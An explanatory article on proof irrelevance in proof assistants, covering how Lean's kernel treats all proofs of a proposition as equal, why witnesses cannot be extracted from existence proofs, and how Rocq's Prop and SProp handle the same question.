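# Proof irrelevance in proof assistants, and why the choice among valid proofs rarely matters

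## What is a proof in a proof assistant, and what does the checker do with it?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs mechanically against fixed logical rules. N. G. de Bruijn's Automath, from the late 1960s, was an early one. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda and Isabelle are widely used today. Mathematicians formalize theorems in them, and engineers use them to show that hardware or software behaves as intended. Avigad (2021), in *Foundations*, treats the engineering work as mathematics too, since one describes the system in mathematical terms, states the properties it should have, and proves that it has them.

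Some proof assistants follow a rule called proof irrelevance, under which any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. Ordinary mathematics has little use for this rule, because a proof there is a piece of writing addressed to other mathematicians. In Lean, a proof is a formal expression that can be part of other expressions, just as a number can, so it makes sense to ask whether two proofs are equal.

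### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Lean's language is a version of dependent type theory. Every expression, or term, has a type, which determines how it can be used. For example, `3` has the type `Nat` of natural numbers, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has the type `Nat → Nat`. The notation `t : α` means that the term `t` has type `α`. The theory is called "dependent" because types can depend on values, so for each natural number `n` there can be a type of lists of length `n`.

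Dependent type theory can use a single category of expressions for objects, statements and proofs, which set theory keeps in separate layers of language. An expression's type determines whether it is a number, a statement or a proof. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, starts with a type `Prop`, whose members are propositions, or formal statements that one can try to prove. For each proposition `p`, it adds a type `Proof p` whose members are the proofs of `p`. It then drops `Proof` as unnecessary and treats `p` itself as the type of its own proofs. `t : p` now means "`t` is a proof of `p`", and proving a theorem means building a term of the right type. Logicians call this idea propositions as types, or the Curry–Howard correspondence, after Haskell Curry and William Howard.

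A proposition need not be true. The course page *Types and terms* gives `2 + 2 = 4` and `2 + 2 = 5` as members of `Prop`. Both are valid types, but nobody can build a term of type `2 + 2 = 5`.

The logical connectives correspond to constructions that programmers already use. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. For example, the proposition `p → q → p` means that if p holds, then p still holds if q also holds. Its proof is `fun hp hq => hp`, a function that takes a proof `hp` of p and a proof `hq` of q and returns `hp`. A programmer would write the same thing for a function that takes two pieces of data and returns the first. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, and the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" swaps the components. A proof that every x has some property P is a function that takes any x and returns a proof that this x has P. A proof that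 there exists an x with property P is a pair consisting of a particular object, called the witness, and a proof that the witness has P.

Lean's textbook describes two ways to read this scheme. On the constructive reading, a proposition specifies a sort of data, and a proof is a piece of data of that sort. The scheme can also be read as "a simple coding trick", in which a false proposition is an empty type and a true proposition is a type with a single element, which represents only the fact that the proposition is true. For example, `fun a b => a` and `fun a b => b` both prove the proposition `p → p → p`. The first returns its first argument and the second returns its second, so they are different programs, and the constructive reading naturally counts them as two proofs. On the coding-trick reading they are one fact written in two ways, and Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs,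 treats them that way.

### Prop and data

Lean arranges its types in a hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. `Prop` is the lowest universe and `Type` is the next one up. The proposition `2 + 2 = 4` belongs to `Prop`, and `Nat` belongs to `Type`. Numbers, lists and ordinary functions are not proofs but data, meaning things whose values matter to a computation, and their types belong to `Type`.

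Lean has separate constructions for propositions and data, even when they otherwise look identical. A pair of proofs has type `p ∧ q`, which is a proposition, while a pair of data values has type `α × β`, which is a type of data. A user cannot put `∧` between two types of data or `×` between two propositions. Lean makes the same distinction for existence. "There exists a number with property P" is a proposition, even though any proof of it contains a number. A different type, written `{x // P x}`, consists of numbers packaged with proofs that they have P, and it counts as data. The distinction determines what a user can later do with the number.

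On this view, a theorem is a kind of definition. Writing `theorem t1 : p → q → p := fun hp hq => hp` defines `t1` as the function `fun hp hq => hp`, and the kernel checks it like any other definition. The rest of Lean treats theorems slightly differently. Later results normally depend only on the fact that a proof exists, so Lean rarely has to inspect a finished proof and can check many proofs in parallel.

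### From source text to the kernel

Hardly anyone writes a long proof term by hand. Users mostly write tactics, which are commands like "argue by induction on n" or "simplify both sides", and Lean assembles the term.

Lean's reference manual describes how Lean processes and checks a file. A parser turns characters into a syntax tree, and macro expansion rewrites shorthand into more basic syntax. The elaborator then infers types that the user left out, works out which kind of addition a `+` stands for, runs the tactics, and translates pattern matching and recursion into the few primitive forms of the core language. The result is a fully explicit term, called the proof term, which Lean can display on request. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* show the term for a tactic proof of modus ponens (from "p implies q" and p, conclude q). It is `fun f p => f p`, which applies the function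 f to the argument p. Terms for serious theorems are much larger, but their size is limited because they refer to earlier lemmas by name instead of copying out their proofs. According to the notes, this sharing makes a library of 283,000 theorems feasible.

The proof term then goes to the kernel. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, the kernel infers the term's type and tests whether it matches the type the user declared, which is the theorem's statement. Suppose the earlier term `fun hp hq => hp` is declared as a proof of `p → q → p`. The kernel assumes `hp : p` and `hq : q`, finds that the body `hp` has type `p`, and infers `p → q → p` for the whole term, which matches the declared type. If the body were `hq` instead, the kernel would infer `p → q → q`, find that `q` does not match `p`, and reject the term.

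The elaborator fills in missing arguments and finds the lemmas a proof needs, so the kernel only has to check the finished term. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid term, the kernel's type check rejects it, which is why Lean's developers hold that bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if its users can ignore how a proof was found and trust only a small checker. The kernel applies the same rules to every term, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, an undergraduate, a brute-force search program or a language model produced it.

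Users must still trust the kernel's code, which has had bugs, and the rules it implements. Avigad calls confidence in the rules "a matter of theology as much as science", since it rests on intuition and on respect for how mathematicians have long reasoned. Users also rely on the elaborator, because it produces the formal statement as well as the proof term, and the kernel can't check whether that statement is what the author meant.

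### Two kinds of equality

The kernel checks whether the inferred type and the declared type are *definitionally equal*. This is narrower than mathematical equality, and even in simple arithmetic some expressions are mathematically equal without being definitionally equal.

Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation `succ`, so that 2 is `succ (succ 0)`. Two rules define addition: `n + 0` is `n`, and `n + succ m` is `succ (n + m)`. Applying them to 2 + 2 gives

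`2 + 2  ⟶  succ (2 + 1)  ⟶  succ (succ (2 + 0))  ⟶  succ (succ 2)`

and the last expression is 4. The kernel can carry out this calculation unaided (in practice it has a faster method for numerals), so 2 + 2 and 4 are definitionally equal. The proof of `2 + 2 = 4` is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. As *Notes on Lean* explains, `rfl` proves any equation whose two sides are definitionally equal.

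`rfl` cannot prove `n + m = m + n` when `n` and `m` are variables. The kernel can simplify `n + m` only if `m` is 0 or a successor, and here `m` is a variable. It cannot simplify `m + n` for the same reason, and the two expressions differ, so `rfl` fails. The equation is still true, but someone has to prove it, by induction on `m`. When `m` is 0, the left side computes to `n`, but the right side, `0 + n`, does not simplify and needs a small induction. When `m` goes up by one, the left side computes to `succ (n + m)`, and a further lemma turns the right side into `succ (m + n)`. The finished proof is a term of type `n + m = m + n`. The two sums are *provably equal* (Avigad's word is "propositionally"), which means that someone has supplied a proof of the proposition that they are equal.

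The difference has practical effects because types can contain numbers. Lean accepts a list of length 2 + 2 wherever it expects a list of length 4. But to use a list of length `n + m` where Lean expects one of length `m + n`, the user has to supply a proof that the lengths are equal, along with an operation that converts the list from one type to the other. The expression for the list then contains a proof, so whether two such lists are equal may seem to depend on whether the proofs inside them are equal.

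According to Avigad, type checking would become undecidable if the kernel treated everything provably equal as definitionally equal, because proving an equation may draw on all of mathematics and no algorithm could decide every case. Some systems, including Nuprl and PVS, do merge the two notions, and their users sometimes have to supply a proof during type checking. Lean limits definitional equality to what the kernel can test mechanically. Most of that is calculation of the kind above, but Lean's manual also includes proof irrelevance, so two proofs of the same proposition count as definitionally equal however differently they are built.

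### What the reader of a theorem receives

Someone who receives a machine-checked theorem gets a statement, a list of axioms and a proof. The kernel's check means that a person doesn't need to read the proof, but they still need to read the statement and the axioms.

A theorem's statement consists of its type and every definition the type depends on, directly or through other definitions. If a file defines "prime" incorrectly, a theorem it proves about primes may be false of actual primes. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The tick marks beside a finished theorem in the editor concern only whether the proof is valid.

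An axiom is a term that is postulated rather than constructed. Lean lets a user declare an axiom for any proposition, including a false one, so a reader needs to know which axioms a theorem depends on. The command `#print axioms` lists them, including those inherited from earlier lemmas. A gap left in a proof also appears in the list, as `sorryAx`.

The proof is the term itself. Someone might read it to learn why the theorem is true or to borrow a technique, but a reader who accepts the statement, the axioms and the kernel can believe the theorem without reading the proof.

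### Two proofs that there is a prime greater than 5

The proposition "there is a prime greater than 5" looks like this in Lean:

`∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ 5 < p`

Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes gives one proof that there is a prime greater than 5. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so 5! + 1 = 121 has one. That factor cannot be 2, 3 or 5, because each of those divides 120 and so leaves a remainder of 1 when dividing 121. It must therefore be greater than 5. Since 121 = 11 × 11, the prime found this way is 11.

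Bertrand's postulate, which is a theorem despite its name, gives another. For every whole number n ≥ 1, there is a prime greater than n and at most 2n. For n = 5, the candidates are 6 through 10, and 7 is the only prime among them.

With the witnesses written as numerals, the proof terms are `⟨11, h₁₁⟩` and `⟨7, h₇⟩`, where `h₁₁` is a proof that 11 is prime and greater than 5, and `h₇` is a proof of the same about 7. (A faithful formalization of Euclid might instead use the expression "the smallest prime factor of 5! + 1" as its witness, which computes to 11.) The inner proofs `h₁₁` and `h₇` prove different propositions, so they are not interchangeable. But when the kernel checks the two pairs, it assigns both the type `∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ 5 < p`, which mentions neither 11 nor 7, so both pairs are valid proofs of the same proposition.

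A mathematician would still call them different proofs, and not only because one uses 11 and the other uses 7. For a general n, Euclid's argument gives a prime between n and n! + 1, a range that grows enormously, while Bertrand's postulate gives a prime greater than n and at most 2n. Anyone who needs the tighter bound can put it in the statement and ask for a prime greater than 5 and at most 10. That is a new proposition, and 11 is not a witness for it. The original proposition has no upper bound, so Euclid's proof and Bertrand's are both valid proofs of it. Printing the two terms shows 11 in one and 7 in the other. Whether a later theorem or program in Lean could recover that difference depends on what the rules allow it to do with a proof once the kernel has accepted it.

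## How does Lean make all proofs of one proposition equal?

Lean has a specific rule for this, called definitional proof irrelevance. If `P` is a proposition and `h₁` and `h₂` are both proofs of `P`, then `h₁` and `h₂` are definitionally equal. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, sets out Lean's type theory as a short list of formal rules, of which this is one:

`P : Prop,  h₁ : P,  h₂ : P   ⟹   h₁ ≡ h₂`

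The sign `≡` means definitional equality. The three premises are the only conditions, so two proofs can differ in length, method or the axioms they use and still be definitionally equal.

Call the two earlier proofs that there is a prime greater than 5 `euclid`, which is `⟨11, h₁₁⟩`, and `bertrand`, which is `⟨7, h₇⟩`. By this rule, `rfl` proves `euclid = bertrand`. When Rademaker (2024), in *proof irrelevant*, asked on the Lean community's chat forum how the system implements the rule, Florent Schaffhauser replied with the general version, a one-line theorem from Lean's core library:

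`theorem proof_irrel {a : Prop} (h₁ h₂ : a) : h₁ = h₂ := rfl`

Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal is definitional, so the kernel applies it automatically. Without this rule, users could still prove the equality, and Schaffhauser sketches the argument. Any proposition that has a proof is logically equivalent to `True`, an axiom called propositional extensionality makes logically equivalent propositions equal, and `True` has only one proof. But this argument gives only provable equality, so users would have to supply it whenever two expressions differed in a proof.

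### The kernel's test

*Definitional equality*, a chapter of the guide for people writing their own checkers, gives the test in a few lines of pseudocode. To compare two expressions `p` and `q`, the kernel does the following:

1. It infers the type `S` of `p` and the type `T` of `q`.
2. It infers the types of `S` and `T` and checks that both are `Prop`. If they are, `p` and `q` are proofs.
3. It checks that `S` and `T` are definitionally equal.

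If all three steps succeed, the kernel reports that `p` and `q` are equal after comparing only their propositions. For `euclid` and `bertrand`, the inferred types are the same existence statement, so the kernel doesn't need to open the pairs and compare 11 with 7.

The inner proofs `h₁₁` and `h₇` fail at step 3 because they prove different propositions. The numbers 11 and 7 fail at step 2 because `Nat` is not a proposition. A checker that left out step 2 would treat all natural numbers as equal. The Lean Kernel Arena site, which runs many Lean checkers on the same test files, includes a file for this mistake. The file, *Test "tutorial/105_proofIrrelevanceBad"*, applies proof irrelevance to elements of an ordinary type. Seventeen of the listed checkers reject it, and only "parse-only" accepts it.

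A checker can sometimes skip step 3 as well. Suppose it is comparing `f a h b` with `f a' h' b'`, where `h` and `h'` are proofs and both expressions are already known to be well typed. Once it finds that `a` equals `a'`, the two proofs must have the same expected type, since `f` and its earlier arguments fix that type. The experimental checker described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* uses this shortcut. It rejected all 49 test files it should have rejected and accepted 100 of the 102 it should have accepted.

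Proof irrelevance is unusual among definitional equalities. A calculation step, such as replacing `n + 0` with `n`, has a direction. Kyle Miller, replying to Ping J (2025) in *why proof irrelevance?*, points out that proof irrelevance has none. Either of `euclid` and `bertrand` can replace the other, but neither is the other's simplified form.

### What users get from the rule

In everyday use, proof irrelevance helps with data that carries proofs, such as the elements of `{x // Nat.Prime x}`. One file might contain `⟨7, h⟩`, where `h` was proved by trial division, and another might contain `⟨7, h'⟩`, where `h'` comes from a general theorem. A mathematician would call both of these the prime 7, and in Lean they are equal because their first components are the same and any two proofs of `Nat.Prime 7` are equal.

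The same reasoning covers every type of the form `{x // Q x}`. To show that two elements are equal, a user only has to show that their values are equal and can ignore the proofs. If the values are only provably equal, the user first rewrites one into the other with that equation, so that both proofs are about the same value. If Lean counted proofs as distinct, there could be several copies of the prime 7, and a theorem that there is exactly one prime between 5 and 10 could fail.

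Some of this may not need a special rule. In the discussion with Ping J, Riccardo Brasca gave the example of `Fin n`, the type of natural numbers below `n`, where without proof irrelevance two elements might have the same value and still differ. Schaffhauser answered that this cannot happen for natural numbers, even without a special rule. There is a procedure for deciding whether two natural numbers are equal, and Michael Hedberg's theorem shows that in any type with such a procedure, any two proofs of an equation are equal. Brasca then changed his example to the nonnegative real numbers, for which no such procedure exists. Lean has the rule built in, so its users don't have to consider which case they are in.

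The rule also helps with casts, which use a proof of an equation to convert a value from one type to another. For example, a proof of `n + m = m + n` can convert a list of length `n + m` to one of length `m + n`. In Lean, `h ▸ t` is the value `t` cast along the proof `h`. If `p` and `q` are different proofs of the same equation, then `p ▸ t` and `q ▸ t` are definitionally equal. Without the rule, as Fernando Chu notes in the same discussion, one would first have to prove `p = q` and then apply a lemma to transfer that equality to the lists.

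Casting a value `r` along any proof `h` of `a = a` gives a result definitionally equal to `r`. Miller explains that reflexivity also proves `a = a`, so `h` is definitionally equal to the reflexivity proof, and a cast along reflexivity computes to the original value. `rfl` therefore proves that `h ▸ r` equals `r`. The kernel replaces `h` with the reflexivity proof during computation, a step that Vaishnav (2025) calls K-like reduction. It can do so only if it can establish that the two sides of the equation are definitionally equal. It cannot do this for `n + m` and `m + n` when `n` and `m` are variables, so a cast from length `n + m` to length `m + n` does not reduce.

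### Why no function can return the witness

`euclid` contains the number 11, and it is natural to want a function that returns it:

`def getWitness (h : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ 5 < p) : Nat := match h with | ⟨x, _⟩ => x`

The `match` takes the pair apart, and the function returns the first component. For an ordinary pair of data this would be fine. But suppose Lean accepted it here:

1. `getWitness euclid` computes to 11.
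2. `getWitness bertrand` computes to 7.
3. By proof irrelevance, `euclid` and `bertrand` are equal.
4. A function returns equal results for equal arguments, so `getWitness euclid = getWitness bertrand`.
5. Therefore 11 = 7.

Lean can also prove that 11 and 7 are different, so accepting `getWitness` would create a contradiction, from which Lean could prove any proposition, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *About: propRecLargeElim*, which explains the error message that such a function triggers, gives the same derivation for "there is a number greater than 0", using witnesses 1 and 2 to conclude that 1 = 2.

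Lean blocks the argument before step 1. Taking a proof apart to build something else is called elimination, and Lean normally allows it only when the result is itself a proof. Each type that a user defines by listing its constructors comes with a function called a recursor, which determines how one may use the type's elements. On slides from 2025, Carneiro (2025) shows the recursor for "there exists", which in Lean's notation is roughly

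`∀ C : Prop, (∀ x, Q x → C) → (∃ x, Q x) → C`

This is the familiar way of reasoning from an existence claim. To prove `C`, it is enough to take an arbitrary `x` with property `Q` and show that `C` follows. The type begins by requiring `C` to be a proposition, so `C` cannot be `Nat`. The definition of `getWitness` needs `C` to be `Nat`, so Lean rejects it with the message that the eliminator for existence "can only eliminate into `Prop`".

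Elimination into `Prop` is harmless because the result is also subject to proof irrelevance. For example, suppose we prove that if there is a prime greater than 5, then there is a prime greater than 4. The proof takes the given pair apart, keeps the witness, and makes a new pair using the fact that anything greater than 5 is greater than 4. It returns a pair containing 11 when given `euclid` and a pair containing 7 when given `bertrand`. These outputs prove the same proposition, so they are equal, as the outputs of a function on equal inputs should be. The witness can pass through any number of proofs this way without any computation depending on it.

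The restriction can surprise users even in the middle of a proof. In the manual's example, the user has a proof that a type `α` has at least one element, and wants to show that some `x` in `α` either has a property or lacks it. The user might first define a value `val` of type `α` by unpacking the nonemptiness proof, and then reason about `val`. Lean rejects this because `val` is data, even though the final result is a proof. The same argument works if the `match` that unpacks the nonemptiness proof encloses the rest of the argument, so that it returns the finished existence proof instead of data.

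Reordering does not fix `getWitness`, but The Lean Language Reference gives two repairs. The function can return a proof instead of a number, which turns it into the recursor above, or it can take a dependent pair that counts as data, such as an element of `{p // Nat.Prime p ∧ 5 < p}`. Lean allows the number to be read out of such a pair because proof irrelevance does not apply to the pair, so `⟨11, h₁₁⟩` and `⟨7, h₇⟩` are different elements of that type. Someone who wants others to compute with the witness has to choose this kind of pair when writing the type.

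### Propositions with only one possible content

Lean restricts getting data from proofs, but makes an exception for propositions whose proofs contain nothing that could distinguish them. The exception is called subsingleton elimination, because a type with at most one element is a subsingleton. Without it, Lean would have to rule out casts, which use a proof of an equation to produce data such as a list or a number.

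Under proof irrelevance every proposition has at most one element, so the exception needs a narrower test based on how the proposition is defined. The Lean Language Reference's *Inductive Types* says the proposition must have at most one constructor, meaning one basic way of proving it, and each argument of that constructor must be either a proof or something that already appears in the statement. Taking such a proof apart therefore yields no data that isn't already in the statement.

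| Proposition | What a proof is built from | Can a proof produce data? |
|---|---|---|
| `False` | nothing, as there is no constructor | yes |
| `p ∧ q` | a proof of `p` and a proof of `q` | yes |
| `a = b` | reflexivity, on a term already in the statement | yes |
| `p ∨ q` | a proof of `p`, or a proof of `q` | no |
| `∃ x, Q x` | a witness and a proof about it | no |

"Or" fails because it has two constructors. In his answer to Lee (2020), *Please Eliminate My Large Questions*, Chris Hughes explains that a function could otherwise return one value for a proof of the left side and another for a proof of the right side, although the two proofs are equal. This would give 0 = 1, just as `getWitness` gives 11 = 7. A program that depends on which side holds must take data instead. For "p or not p", Lean has the type `Decidable p`, whose elements record which one holds, and if-then-else expressions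 use it.

"There exists" fails the test because its only constructor stores a witness that the statement doesn't mention. Lean deliberately checks only the general form of "there exists", not what one could prove about a particular case, so even `∃ x : Nat, x = 3` fails, although its only possible witness is 3. This lets Lean apply the test mechanically, without asking users to prove uniqueness.

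Hughes also lists accessibility among the propositions that pass, and Lean's treatment of recursion relies on it. An element `x` is accessible under some ordering if everything below `x` is accessible, which rules out endless descent from `x`. Some recursive functions call themselves on arguments that are smaller only in such an ordering. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, for example, calls itself on a remainder. Lean can define such a function by recursion on a proof that its argument is accessible. That proof has one constructor, which takes `x`, already named in the statement, and proofs that the elements below `x` are accessible. So it qualifies, and a recursion that follows it may return a number. (The kernel can have trouble calculating with these proofs, which is one of the rule's costs.)

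### Classical.choose

After proving that a prime with some property exists, mathematicians often say "let p be such a prime" and go on to use p as a number. Lean has an axiom for this, `Classical.choice`. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 describes it, in *Axioms and Computation*, as a function that takes a proof that a type is nonempty and returns an element of that type. Users mostly use it through two derived tools. If `h` proves `∃ x, Q x`, then `Classical.choose h` is an element, and `Classical.choose_spec h` is a proof that this element has property `Q`.

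`choose` has the same type as the forbidden `getWitness`, but the derivation of 11 = 7 does not work for it. That derivation needed the function applied to `⟨11, h₁₁⟩` to compute to 11, and no rule of Lean makes `choose euclid` compute to 11 or any other number. Since `euclid` and `bertrand` are equal, `choose euclid` and `choose bertrand` are the same number, and `choose_spec` proves that this number is a prime greater than 5. The existence statement is not enough to prove whether it is 7, 11, 101 or another such prime.

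The definition loses the witness in its second step. Lean first unpacks `h` and uses its witness to prove that the type `{x // Q x}` is nonempty, which is allowed because nonemptiness is a proposition. `Classical.choice` then turns that proof into an element of the type. This axiom has no body or computation rule, so it cannot return the element used in the proof.

What `choose` returns can still depend on the proposition. If it is applied to a proof that there is a prime greater than 5 and at most 10, `choose_spec` shows that the returned number is a prime in that range, so it must be 7. If the particular number matters, the statement has to include enough to determine it. Often it doesn't matter, as in an example from *The axiom of choice*, part of the course notes at Imperial College London, which uses the polynomial X⁵ + X + 37. The fundamental theorem of algebra guarantees that this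 polynomial has a complex root, and `Classical.choose` can turn that guarantee into a definite complex number to calculate with. The polynomial has several roots, but a mathematician who needs only some root has no reason to care which one this is.

Lean cannot generate code for a definition that gets its data from `choice`, so it requires the user to mark the definition `noncomputable`.

### Erasure

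Many Lean definitions are programs, and the compiler removes every proof from them before it produces code. This is possible because restricted elimination prevents any number, list or branch in the program from depending on the contents of a proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, the constructor of `Fin n` formally takes three arguments (`n`, a value, and a proof that the value is less than `n`), but the compiled version takes only two. An element of `{x // Nat.Prime x}` has the same representation in memory as the number itself, so the proof of primality uses no memory or time when the program runs.

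Erasure also lets programs use proofs that can't be executed. Lean's manual has a function `nextOdd` that takes a number `k` and returns an odd number equal to `k` or `k + 1`, along with a proof of that fact. The proof depends on the axiom `Classical.choice`, but the function still compiles because the axiom occurs only in the proof. It returns 5 for both 4 and 5.

Compiled code can finish some calculations that the kernel can't. The textbook defines two functions, `f x = x` and `g x = 0 + x`, proves them equal using function extensionality, a principle based on an axiom, and casts the number 0 along that proof. The type is `Nat` before and after the cast. But `f` and `g` are not definitionally equal, so the kernel cannot replace the proof with reflexivity, and the command `#reduce`, which calculates by the kernel's rules, leaves the cast in place. The command `#eval` runs the program with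 proofs and casts erased, and prints 0. Erasing proofs assumes that the program doesn't need the witness from an existence proof. When people extract programs from existence proofs, the witness is the output, so it must be kept.

### Opacity

Theorems in Lean also differ from other definitions in being opaque, a property people easily confuse with proof irrelevance. When a user defines `double n` as `2 * n`, Lean can unfold the name, that is, replace `double n` with `2 * n` during a calculation. Lean normally does not replace the name of a theorem with its proof in this way. The course page *theorem, lemma, example, and def* (2026) recommends `def` for data and `theorem` for proofs for this reason.

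Opacity concerns whether Lean replaces a name by its body, and irrelevance concerns whether two proofs are equal. Each can occur without the other. A proof written with `def`, which Lean can unfold, is still equal to every other proof of its proposition. And a user can stop Lean from unfolding the definition of a number, but that doesn't make the number equal to other numbers. Jannis Limperg explained the distinction to Rademaker, who had asked about both at once. The Lean Language Reference's *Theorems* gives irrelevance as the reason theorems are opaque by default, since unfolding a proof is seldom useful when all proofs of its proposition are equal.

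In November 2025 Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, moved to a module system, in which a file no longer shares all of its contents with the files that import it. Morrison (2025), in *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, demonstrated the effect by editing a proof in the middle of the library and rebuilding everything instantly. Later files had used only the theorem's statement, so Lean did not need to recheck them. Sebastian Ullrich added that the memory needed to build or open Mathlib had fallen by 2.8 gigabytes, or 48 percent.

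Hiding the body of a definition that produces data can cause more problems. In the same discussion, Junyan Xu reported that `rfl` had stopped proving `Nat.log2 1 = 0`, an equation about whole-number logarithms. The file that defines `log2` did not expose its body, so the kernel could not compute `Nat.log2 1`. Xu had to ask for the definition to be exposed or use a lemma about it.

In *Module system weirdness*, Loeffler (2026) asked why Lean distinguishes exposed from hidden proofs, given that all proofs of a proposition are equal. A tactic for displaying the current goal had failed with a confusing error because a background proof referred to a private lemma. Johan Commelin replied that the distinction is meaningless for the kernel, but that other parts of Lean can read an exposed proof. For example, a tactic could read the proof of an earlier theorem and try the same strategy, so it might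 succeed with one proof of that theorem and fail with another. If it succeeds, the kernel still checks the new proof.

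## How do Rocq, Agda and other systems treat two proofs of one theorem?

The idea that all proofs of a proposition should count as equal is about four decades older than Lean. Pezlar (2024), in *A logic of judgmental existence and its relation to proof irrelevance*, traces it back at least to a 1974 paper by de Bruijn, which describes a family of extensions to Automath called AUT-4. On paper, the logarithm takes one argument, a positive number, but in a language like Automath, where proofs are terms, it takes two, a number x and a proof that x is positive. Two different proofs of positivity, p and q, then give two expressions, log(x, p) and log(x, q), for what a mathematician would call one number. AUT-4 gives proofs their own level in the language and treats any two proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal, which makes the two logarithms definitionally equal as well.

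Designers of later systems have disagreed about whether a true proposition should come with a particular proof or be what Pezlar calls "just true", meaning only that a proof exists. Their systems therefore treat `euclid` and `bertrand`, the two proofs that there is a prime greater than 5, differently. In Lean, `rfl` proves `euclid = bertrand`. In Rocq's traditional universe of propositions, users can prove neither that the two are equal nor that they differ. In ordinary Agda, users can prove that they differ. In the HOL family of provers, users cannot state either claim.

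### Rocq's Prop

Rocq separates propositions from data much as Lean does, by putting propositions in a universe called `Prop`. A proof can be used to produce data only if its proposition has at most one constructor, and that constructor takes only proofs as arguments. This rule, called singleton elimination, is close to Lean's. It rules out `getWitness` and makes extraction possible. Extraction is Rocq's counterpart to Lean's erasure, and turns a verified development into an ordinary functional program.

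*The Rooster and the Syntactic Bracket* (Herbelin and Spiwack, 2013) describes a proposition in `Prop` as an ordinary data type inside a bracket. This makes the restriction easier to see, because it applies only to opening the bracket. For example, "There exists a prime greater than 5" is the type of pairs containing a prime and a proof that it is greater than 5, placed inside a bracket that hides the prime from programs.

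Rocq restricts elimination from proofs, as Lean does, but lacks Lean's rule that any two proofs of a proposition are equal. As *The Multiverse* (2021) explains, singleton elimination keeps `Prop` compatible with proof irrelevance but does not impose it. For example, the standard way to show that a proposition's two constructors, `yes` and `no`, differ is to define a predicate that holds for `yes` and fails for `no`. If the constructors were equal, the predicate would have to hold for both. But defining that predicate means computing a proposition from a proof, and Rocq forbids this because the output is a type, not a proof. For the same reason, no one can prove in Rocq that `euclid` and `bertrand` differ.

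Proving that they are equal fails for a simpler reason. Rocq's kernel compares two proofs in `Prop` like any other terms, and it finds 11 in one and 7 in the other. In *Definitional Proof-Irrelevance without K*, Gilbert, Cockx and colleagues (2019) complain that users accept the restrictions that keep `Prop` compatible with irrelevance but get no benefit in return. Their example is a user who defines bounded integers, each one a number `n` packaged with a proof that `n ≤ k`. Adding two of them requires a proof that the sum is still within the bound. To show that this addition is associative, she can use the associativity of ordinary addition for the numbers, but she must also show that the different proofs about the bound on the two sides are equal. For `≤` she can do this by induction on the proofs. Gilbert and colleagues call her "quite lucky", because for an arbitrary proposition in `Prop`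 no such argument exists and she would have to assume irrelevance as an axiom.

An axiom of proof irrelevance makes two proofs of a theorem provably equal, but not definitionally equal, and it interferes with computation. Felicissimo, Leray and colleagues note in *Definitional Proof Irrelevance Made Accessible* (2026) that postulating irrelevance breaks canonicity, the property that every complete expression for a natural number computes to a numeral. A cast in Rocq computes when the proof of its equation reduces to reflexivity. A proof that comes from an axiom doesn't reduce, so neither the cast nor any number that depends on it can finish computing.

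This difference can surprise people who move proofs between systems. *Definitional equality in a Prop?* (van der Leer, 2024) describes an example from porting material from Lean's Mathlib to UniMath, a library written in Rocq. One Mathlib theorem states that an open set `U` equals its preimage under the identity map, and `rfl` proves it. The UniMath version failed with an error saying that the two sides could not be unified. An open set in Mathlib is a set together with a proof that it is open, and taking the preimage produces the same set with a different proof. Lean's kernel treats the two proofs as equal. Van der Leer had thought of proof irrelevance as an axiom and had not known that Lean builds it in.

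Werner (2008), in *On the Strength of Proof-Irrelevant Type Theories*, had already worked out how a theory like Rocq's could ignore proofs. He marks each variable as computational or not, and replaces every non-computational part of a term with a single dummy symbol. Two terms are then equal if they compute to the same result. Werner's checker could erase all proofs before comparing terms, whereas Lean's kernel recognizes proofs by inferring types during the comparison. His casts, like Lean's, compute when the checker can establish by itself that the two sides of the equation are equal.

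### What "without K" means

Rocq and Agda eventually adopted the design of Gilbert and colleagues. The K in their paper's title is an axiom about proofs of equations. An equation `a = b` has only one constructor, reflexivity, so one might expect every proof of `a = a` to be reflexivity, which is what axiom K states. An equivalent principle, uniqueness of identity proofs (UIP), states that any two proofs of the same equation are equal.

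Neither principle follows from the ordinary induction rule for equality, although equality is defined with a single constructor. The rule reduces a statement about every `b` and every proof of `a = b` to the one case where `b` is `a` and the proof is reflexivity. To derive K, the statement would have to be "this proof equals reflexivity". But reflexivity proves `a = a`, and the proof in question proves `a = b`, so for a general `b` the statement compares terms of different types and Rocq would reject it. Martin Hofmann and Thomas Streicher constructed a model of type theory in which an equation can have several different proofs, which shows that neither principle can be derived from the rule.

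Proof irrelevance implies axiom K, or equivalently uniqueness of identity proofs (UIP), for any equality it covers. Rocq's standard equality is in `Prop`, and users can cast data along equations because it passes the singleton test. If all proofs of the same proposition in `Prop` were also equal, UIP would hold for this equality. Lean's designers accept this consequence. Gilbert and colleagues wanted definitional irrelevance that would leave users free to reject UIP, because some users work with a principle that contradicts it.

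Their solution is a separate universe of strict propositions, which Rocq calls `SProp`. It has the same rule as Lean's `Prop`, so if the bounds on two bounded integers are strict propositions, the user can prove the integers equal by proving only that their numbers are equal. Rocq's kernel identifies irrelevant terms differently from Lean's. It compares terms without their types, so each bound variable is marked to show whether its type is in `SProp`, and the kernel checks these marks before it starts to calculate.

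A user can move between `SProp` and the rest of Rocq with two wrappers. `Squash` turns any type into a strict proposition that is true when the type has an element, and keeps no other information about the type. `Box` turns a strict proposition into an ordinary type, but the result is not definitionally irrelevant. An example in the Rocq manual shows that two elements `x` and `y` of type `Box A` are not definitionally equal. They can still be proved equal by taking both apart.

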